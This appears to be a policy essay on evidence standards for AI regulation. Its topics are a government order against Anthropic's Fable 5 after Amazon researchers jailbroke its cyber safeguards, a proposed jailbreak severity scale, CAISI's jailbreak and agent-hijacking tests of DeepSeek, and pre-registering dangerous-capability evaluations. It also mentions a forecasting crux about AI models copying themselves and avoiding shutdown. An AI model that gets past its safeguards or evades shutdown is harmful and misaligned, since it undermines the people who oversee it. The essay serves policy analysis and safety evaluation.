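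Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's unpublished report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that nobody could prevent this without making it worse at helping defenders. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order. An unnamed source said the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but that is not evidence that she misread the report.

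About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Kahn (2026) quotes their claim that Anthropic's best models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter shows what experts thought of the policy and of AI models in general, but it can't corroborate her reading of the report.

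### What could an outsider check?

Governments ask for very little evidence before they restrict a model. Amazon's report was private, and Lutnick did not explain the national security concern in any detail in his letter. The public knows CAISI's verdict on the safeguards only from Anthropic, the company that most wanted a favourable one.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that, unlike a licence application, such a letter did not need review by other departments. Since the letter went out about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, any government test of the jailbreak must have been quick, though officials could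 have had an older assessment of the underlying model.

Most comparisons with other models came from Anthropic. It reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

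Anthropic was comparing what the jailbreak had produced, while the official was comparing the models behind the safeguards. The few minor flaws that Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 don't show the most an attacker could get. But getting past the safeguards for one kind of request doesn't show that they would fail for a more dangerous kind. The useful test would have been to try the technique on attacks that only Mythos can carry out. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, whereas Anthropic says it exposed none unique to Mythos. Publishing even a redacted version of Amazon's report might have settled this disagreement.

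The mere existence of a jailbreak was weak evidence that a model was unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's account, the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a release is unacceptably dangerous, and testers can find some jailbreak in every dangerous release and in 95% of acceptable ones. Finding one should raise the officials' estimate only to 20.8%. They would learn far more from measuring how much the jailbreak unlocks.

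There was no published threshold either. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system in which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release, but agencies had until August to create a formal process to assess cyber abilities. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new order. After the shutdown, an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. The official announced this rough threshold after applying it and didn't say how anyone would measure a model's level.

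### Did Amazon's report decide the matter?

Amazon's report probably affected the timing, because the government allowed the release on 9 June and acted within a day of Jassy's call. But some officials already wanted controls, and Amazon's findings supported their position. The White House says it first threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

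Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give Anthropic. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited an unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. If that was the main reason, the public argument about the jailbreak was largely irrelevant to the decision. Critics suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

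The reversal is just as hard to interpret. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of a model reaching people who shouldn't have it. According to Cyber Security News (2026), his letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing future models. Only the new classifier dealt directly with Amazon's finding, and it also blocks more harmless coding requests, as Moussouris had predicted. An outsider can't tell whether the classifier or the promises alone would have been enough.

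The government's best defence is that this was an emergency. Officials can't publish instructions for an attack, and a full comparison of models takes longer than an attacker might need. The order also lasted only 18 days. An emergency order can reasonably rest on thin evidence if the government then gathers better evidence and explains what it found. The government lifted this order without publishing such an explanation. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, so the order may influence later releases whether or not the evidence for it was good.

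Others objected to the legal tool. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the ability to use the model crossed the border, but the model never left the United States.

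### A scale for failed safeguards

Anthropic conceded after the dispute that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one. In the early version that Anthropic published, a jailbreak gets a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four things:

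1. Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

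The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing that other models couldn't, so it would presumably score zero on the first question and be rated CJS-0. Anthropic had just lost its main product to that jailbreak and was proposing a standard under which the jailbreak hardly counted, which makes the threshold look chosen to fit the result. But the comparison with existing tools is hard to object to, since it is what "uplift" means. Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, the Washington think tank CNAS had proposed similar criteria, which also distinguish dangerous new abilities from ones already available. Anthropic's scale also lets assessors adjust ratings only upwards, which a company wouldn't choose if it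 simply wanted low scores.

The moving baseline may prove a bigger problem. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for a flaw people can fix. But if several companies release stronger models at about the same time, a jailbreak of any one model adds little to what the others offer, so all the jailbreaks could score low while attackers become much more capable.

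CNAS also differs on who should assess the evidence. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity before the government chooses a response. In June, those tests would have shown whether Fable 5 was unusual.

### Testing Chinese models in public

The previous autumn, CAISI had published much more about its tests of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

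| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
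| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |

Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but tests of three models from one Chinese company can't show that about foreign AI in general. The choice of measures also favoured his conclusion. Buyers can't learn from a finding that one American model was cheaper how the other three American models compared, and NIST's announcement gives no figure for misleading narratives from any government other than China's. The tests were part of a policy programme from the start, since CAISI had been instructed to evaluate Chinese models in President Trump's AI Action Plan.

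CAISI's defenders can point out that the plan was public, so its reason for studying China was known. The private benchmarks made it harder for a developer to have trained for the test. The security gaps were also too large for small changes in method to explain. The gaps' practical importance is less certain, because anyone who downloads an open model, including the OpenAI one in the comparison, can add or remove protections.

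In the DeepSeek announcement, Lutnick's department treated an 8% failure rate under a common jailbreak as a sign of American strength. Less than nine months later, Lutnick restricted an American model after hearing of a single jailbreak. These positions are consistent if a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, which is roughly what officials argued about Mythos. But that argument depends on evidence of the model's capability and of how much the jailbreak exposed, and the department published neither. It had named the models, measures and results in its DeepSeek evaluation, which was not binding, but gave no comparable evidence for the order, which shut down a product that Anthropic says had hundreds of millions of users.

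### When a call for evidence means "not yet"

Anthropic and the security experts asked for better evidence before the government acted. Companies that oppose regulation often ask for the same thing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence can itself bias policy.

Casper and his colleagues argue that companies hold much of the evidence about AI and choose what to disclose. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that they can measure and that have happened before, so an unprecedented or diffuse harm will have less evidence behind it even if it is just as serious. If governments act only on strong evidence, they will systematically neglect such harms. Industries have exploited this demand for evidence before. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s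 called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues therefore recommend that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The comparison with the tobacco industry shows why a company's call for more research deserves suspicion, but it doesn't show that AI is as dangerous as smoking. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and the industry was disputing that evidence. Nobody has comparable data for many of the gravest AI risks. The argument about neglected harms is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But it could support restrictions against almost any harm that is hard to measure, so anyone who uses it needs a way to decide which harms to take seriously.

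In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argue that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should guide policy. They note that policy fields differ in what they accept as credible evidence, and warn against using incomplete evidence as an excuse for inaction. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

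The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but they leave open what should happen to a powerful model while evidence is still being gathered.

One way to tell a sincere request for evidence from a delaying tactic is to ask what finding would be enough. Anthropic's objection in June does fairly well on this test because the company specified the missing evidence, a jailbreak that gave attackers something only Mythos could provide. A company that can't describe any result that would persuade it is asking for a delay. The same question applies to those who want restrictions. Officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but they did not say what test result would have persuaded them to leave Fable 5 online.

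### Who would have to prove what?

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. A fourth proposal, which Anthropic had been circulating privately, leaked in October. The proposals differ in who bears the burden of proof.

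Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a model would stay off the market if the evidence was unclear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unclear evidence would therefore leave the model available. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government power to block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Under either proposal, much would depend on how officials and courts judged danger.

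The right standard of evidence depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Blocking a model then does less harm on average whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If a court requires proof that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, models with a 5–50% chance of being dangerous will stay on sale when the government ought to block them. If a regulator requires the developer to prove that the chance is below 1%, it will block models with a 1–4.8% chance that it ought to allow.

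If a few weeks are enough to find out whether a model is dangerous, and pausing a safe model does only a tenth as much harm as blocking it permanently, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 0.5%. This supports letting governments act quickly on weak evidence, as long as the order expires unless they produce stronger evidence. The June order had no expiry date. Lutnick could lift it when he chose, and Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing what would satisfy him.

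Anthropic's draft would have protected the company in June, unless the government had far stronger evidence than it shared. The draft also fits what Anthropic said at the time, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts". But a capability evaluation can hardly meet the standard set by the word "imminent", because it can show that a model is able to attack a power grid but not that somebody is about to use it for that. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

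An approval rule like Schiff's has the opposite weakness, because a regulator that distrusts or dislikes a company can withhold approval and ask for one more test without ever having to show that the model is dangerous. The burden of proof also affects who has the most reason to influence the evidence. Developers who need approval benefit from tests that dangerous models can pass, while officials who have to persuade a court benefit from tests that flag safe models too.

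## Does fixing the test and the threshold in advance help?

If the Commerce Department had published in May 2026 what test result would lead it to restrict a model, outsiders could have checked in June whether Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 met that standard. If Anthropic had been required to keep its old wording of CB-2 until it judged Mythos 5, nobody could have suspected it of fitting the threshold to the model.

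Pre-registration means recording the method, the analysis and the meaning of each possible result before anyone knows the result. Suppose a laboratory measures whether a model helps people complete an attack, how quickly they work and how highly experts rate their plans. Without a registration, its staff could look at all three results and then pick the one that suits them as the main result. They could also leave out participants who gave up, or decide that a 10-point improvement is small after seeing one. A registration prevents these choices, but it doesn't stop the laboratory from picking a slanted test.

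### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had entered the outcomes of all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

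Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present that benefit as the main finding, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, so it doesn't seem to be explained by more trials comparing new treatments with effective drugs, which makes a benefit harder to find. Drug companies had helped to pay for or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have led to more favourable results. But ordinary heart care had also improved, so new treatments may have had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Because registration began for every trial at once, the comparison can't separate its effect from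 those of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall.

Some psychology journals offer "registered reports", in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Scheel and colleagues thought a plausible reason was that the format reduces false positives or the tendency to publish only successes. Researchers may also choose it for ideas they already doubt.

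Ordinary pre-registration fixes the plan but doesn't commit a journal to publishing the result, and there is weaker evidence that it works. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found no clear difference in how often results were significant or in effect size. The registered studies did have larger samples, with an average of 960 participants against 537. Much of the gap in Scheel's comparison may therefore come from the promise to publish. An AI company that registers a test but can still keep the result private would be adopting the weaker form of pre-registration.

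### Do researchers keep to their plans?

Researchers often depart from the plans they set in advance. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and found undeclared departures from the plan in 58. Together, the 67 trial reports left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 undeclared ones. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials broke.

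Psychologists do no better. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compares 459 registrations with the articles that followed. More than half of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, more than half added an unregistered one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction.

Goldacre's team could find the discrepancies only because the plans were public, so registration still helped. But the team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, and the journals had little interest in the findings. A registry of AI tests would need somebody whose job is to compare each report with its plan.

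### What a registration would contain

A registration for a dangerous-capability evaluation should also specify what decision follows from each result, which most registrations for medical trials don't do. Here is a draft for an imaginary test of hacking ability.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | People with basic computing skills break into a company's network |
| Tasks | Break into a replica network within five days. An outside firm builds the replicas and keeps them secret |
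| Elicitation | The model runs without safeguards. Before the trial, two engineers spend at least four weeks improving its prompts and tools, and log everything they try |
| Comparison | 200 people with the new model, and 200 with the internet and the best AI model that was public a year earlier |
| Threshold | Uplift of 15 percentage points in the share of people who succeed |
| Analysis | A 95% confidence interval for the uplift, counting people who drop out as failures |
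| Decision | Release if the whole interval is below 15. Restrict to vetted users if it is all above 15. Otherwise restrict for 60 days and run a second, larger trial |
| Amendments | Only before anyone sees results, with a date, a reason and an outside body's approval |
| Publication | Within 30 days, whatever the result |

Suppose that 10% of the comparison group succeed. The confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true uplifts that fit the data.

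| Outcome | Success with the new model | Uplift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 14% | 4 | −2 to 10 |
| Fail | 35% | 25 | 17 to 33 |
| Unclear | 22% | 12 | 5 to 19 |

In the unclear case, someone who favours release can truthfully say that the best estimate is below the threshold. Someone who opposes it can truthfully say that the model significantly increases successful attacks. The registration has already settled that neither argument decides the matter and that the company must restrict the model while it runs a larger trial. (The registration should also say what happens if the second trial is unclear, or the restriction could go on forever.)

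This rule gives the company a reason to run a large enough trial. With 20 people in each group, the interval for the difference between them would run from about −19 to 19 percentage points even if both groups had the same 10% success rate, so the model wouldn't pass. The rule can't correct for weak elicitation, though, because weak elicitation lowers the score.

Other tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers, and testers can calculate beforehand how much evidence a clean result would provide, using the formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and both rates are equally likely. If it gives none in 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers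 it only to about 44%, and cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts with no harmful answers. For the rarest harms, no affordable set of fixed prompts is large enough, so a company should say in its registration that a clean result will provide very little evidence about how often they occur.

Kaur also shows that better attacks can substitute for more attempts. If a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A failed attempt wouldn't change those odds if the team would succeed against 90% of both.

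### A registered trial with an unclear result

The laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier came fairly close to this draft. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that they registered the trial before the participants started. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they learned who was in which group. For eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus. One group of 77 had the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 people had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, as did five in the internet-only group.

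Hong and colleagues kept the registered outcome as their main result, but they also reported more alarming findings. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, which suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

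That result isn't very reassuring either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation from their figures rules out an increase of more than about seven percentage points, but not a doubling of the success rate. The models would pass a test with a threshold of 15 percentage points, but the result would be unclear if the threshold were a twofold increase. The researchers didn't have to choose between these thresholds because they weren't deciding whether to release a model, but a company or regulator making that decision would have to, and should choose before seeing the data.

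The trial also shows why a registration needs a rule for amendments. On the second day, so few participants had passed a required pipetting exercise that the team added an easier standard for moving on to later tasks. The change was sensible, and readers can judge it because the team disclosed it.

### What have AI researchers proposed and adopted?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to show that it had considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous ones, and that the testers had brought out the model's full ability. Using the tests to predict the abilities of future models would require seven more assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear before the danger does. Outside experts would review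 the developer's arguments, and development would stop if the arguments were inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart believe many of these assumptions can't currently be justified. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where colleagues have proposed an international halt to dangerous AI advances. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, a developer could have to stop no matter how badly its model did on the tests. That may be right if the danger is grave enough, but the decision would then depend on the standard of proof and hardly at all on the test.

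Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that tests can show the least a model can do but not the most. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% at exploiting a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it scored 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. If a registration had fixed the first method, evaluators would have honestly reported 5%, badly understating what the model could do. The draft above therefore sets a minimum effort for elicitation but no maximum.

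Reporting standards are less demanding. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 things that a company should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. These include which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, what would prove the company's conclusion wrong, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. A company that didn't register them can meet the last criterion by saying so, which would at least let readers know.

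Companies and other testers still leave out more basic information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Their reporting format doesn't cover commitments made before a test, which it leaves to separate registries.

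Unlike in medicine, a researcher testing an existing AI model can run it hundreds of times first and then register whichever version of the test worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested in 2,430 different ways whether AI models let an irrelevant number influence their estimates, as people do. Depending on the choice of model, prompt and analysis, a researcher could have reported a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Vaccaro's template for registrations therefore asks researchers to disclose which prompts and models they tried beforehand.

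In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest registering a study before the model it will use exists. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on tasks where they knew the right answer, such as estimating how many academic reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They registered their plan in March 2026 and ran it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Seven combinations had given a false result on the previous model, and six of those seven did not give one on the new model. But in their tests on a wider set of models, more than a quarter of the false results carried over. An AI company could use the same method by registering its tests before it finishes training a model.

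So far, outside researchers have registered their studies more readily than developers have. Besides the trials above, Reuel and colleagues registered their literature review, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics test AI models, had a registered plan and lists its departures from it. But *Reproducibility* (2025) points out that AI journals and conferences don't require registration. Safety frameworks do part of what registration does by fixing thresholds in advance, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to also define the tests in advance.

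### Can a registration survive fast progress, secrecy and self-interest?

Tests go out of date quickly. Two new models came out during Hong's eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's data on task lengths to simulate how late evaluators would notice new abilities, and found substantial delays when budgets were tight. METR's method of fitting a curve to success rates shortened the delays in the simulation, and Bova recommends using it more widely. Registrations could also have expiry dates and list the harder tasks that testers will add once models solve the current ones.

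Some details in a registration have to stay secret. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in its report. The company could also deposit a sealed copy of its registration with that body before testing starts. If it published a digital fingerprint of the document, anyone who saw the document later could check that nobody had altered it. The independent body also needs to know how many plans there are, because a company could otherwise seal ten different plans and later reveal only the one that fits its results.

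A company that writes its own rules can amend them, and its reasons may be good. It could partly guard against abuse by applying each amendment only to models it hasn't begun to test, and by publishing the next result under both the old rule and the new one. But as the medical journals showed, a promise to follow rules means little if nobody enforces it. A law could let a regulator refuse a company's amendments. Officials who set their own thresholds would need a similar check, perhaps from a court, since they may want to change a rule when a model they dislike passes.

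An institution can still choose a convenient threshold from the start, and there is no good answer to this objection. In the unclear case above, the uplift was probably between 5 and 19 points. The model would have passed with a threshold of 20 and failed with a threshold of 4, and in both cases everyone would have followed the registration. Reviewers who see the threshold before the results can catch an absurd one, such as the fivefold improvement that no plan in Anthropic's trial could have reached. But they can't determine the correct threshold, because it depends on how much danger people should accept in return for a useful model, and reasonable reviewers disagree about that.

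Setting the threshold in advance helps if nobody can yet guess which side it will favour. But a developer can usually predict roughly how its next model will score from the last one's score, so the threshold would have to be set several models ahead, and the test may be out of date by the time those models arrive.

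## Do rival models and outside evaluators help?

An institution that registers its test can still choose one that favours the answer it wants, but people who would prefer a different answer are likely to notice. Rival teams can study the same question separately, as the groups of epidemic modellers did. Opponents can agree on a test before either side knows the result. Outsiders can also get access to an institution's evidence and check a claim it has already made.

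### Twenty-nine answers to one question

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. The teams' estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to odds almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher odds. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

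The teams had little reason to want a particular answer, and they commented on one another's methods before finishing. They still used 21 combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation. An official who hired only one of these teams might, by chance, have got a reassuring answer or an alarming one. With all 29 results, the official could have seen that most teams found a modest increase.

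Beliefs seem to matter more when the question is political. Borjas and Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, studied 71 teams that used the same data to estimate whether immigration changes public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. The researchers' views were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the teams may have contributed.

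Adding teams helps less if they all make the same mistake. Suppose ten teams forecast when AI will reach some ability, and each is typically wrong by ten months. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts will typically be wrong by about three months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the teams rely on the same benchmark, the average will typically be wrong by about seven months.

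### The CIA's rival panel

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let three panels of outsiders challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet military power. Advisers to President Ford had pressed for the exercise because they thought the agency was underrating the threat. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its report acknowledged that the organisers had picked members known for a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts held.

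Team B had some grounds for criticizing the CIA. The agency had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s, and Team B thought its analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did. But the panel then overstated Soviet strength. Cahn (1993) recounts in *Team B* that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was 235. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sonar but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, a line of reasoning under which no observation could have reassured it.

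Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, reviewed the declassified records in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (2003). He concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its specific corrections always made the threat look bigger.

The exercise also became a political instrument. Its conclusions leaked to the press within weeks. Several members belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a new group that campaigned for a military build-up, and they could now present their view as the finding of an official review. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion.

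A second panel that thought the CIA too alarmist would have made the exercise fairer. Reviews of AI tests would also be fairer with critics from both sides. Otherwise, a ministry that wants restrictions could appoint only pessimists to attack a reassuring test, or a company could appoint only optimists to attack an alarming one. Even if the critics were sincere and worked hard, the institution would have steered the result by choosing them.

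### Tests that opponents agree on

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people (*Income and Emotional Well-Being*, 2023). They could settle the dispute because they both accepted the data.

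The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk, where no such data existed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute recruited 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would most change the participants' estimates of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

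Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The concerned group's final median estimate was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

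That crux mattered to both groups. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them more, while the concerned group would worry somewhat less if years of progress produced no such finding. Otherwise, the concerned group's main cruxes were about research on controlling AI, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power.

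A question can help an observer decide between two groups only if the groups give different odds for the answer. Suppose the concerned group gives a 60% chance that testers will find the dangerous ability, and the sceptics give 10%. An observer who starts out thinking each group is equally likely to be right should then put the chance that the concerned group is right at 86% if testers find the ability, and at 31% if they don't. If both groups give a 30% chance, neither result should change the observer's view of who is right. Most of the disagreement in the study was not about what would happen by 2030, so near-term tests had little chance of resolving it.

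The groups were much closer on a broader question over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. Much of the dispute was therefore about when and how things might go wrong. The sample was small and not random, so these medians can't represent experts in general.

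*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about how soon AI will become extremely powerful. In a joint 2025 essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, writers from both sides still disagreed about this, but they agreed that AI should not yet control critical systems, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments need to be able to track AI's abilities. Opponents may get further by looking for policies both would accept than by trying to agree on a probability.

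### Testing a policy against a scenario

Someone can also test a policy by writing out in detail what would happen after a government adopted it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, argues that many proposals fail this test. Someone who wants to "beat China" to human-level AI, for example, has to say what America would do in the year before China caught up. An advocate of retraining displaced workers has to say which jobs AI couldn't soon do too.

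The AI Futures Project found a fault in its own plan this way. In its planned scenario, America and China agreed to pause AI development, but each would have needed technology to check that the other was complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this also changed the group's policy priorities.

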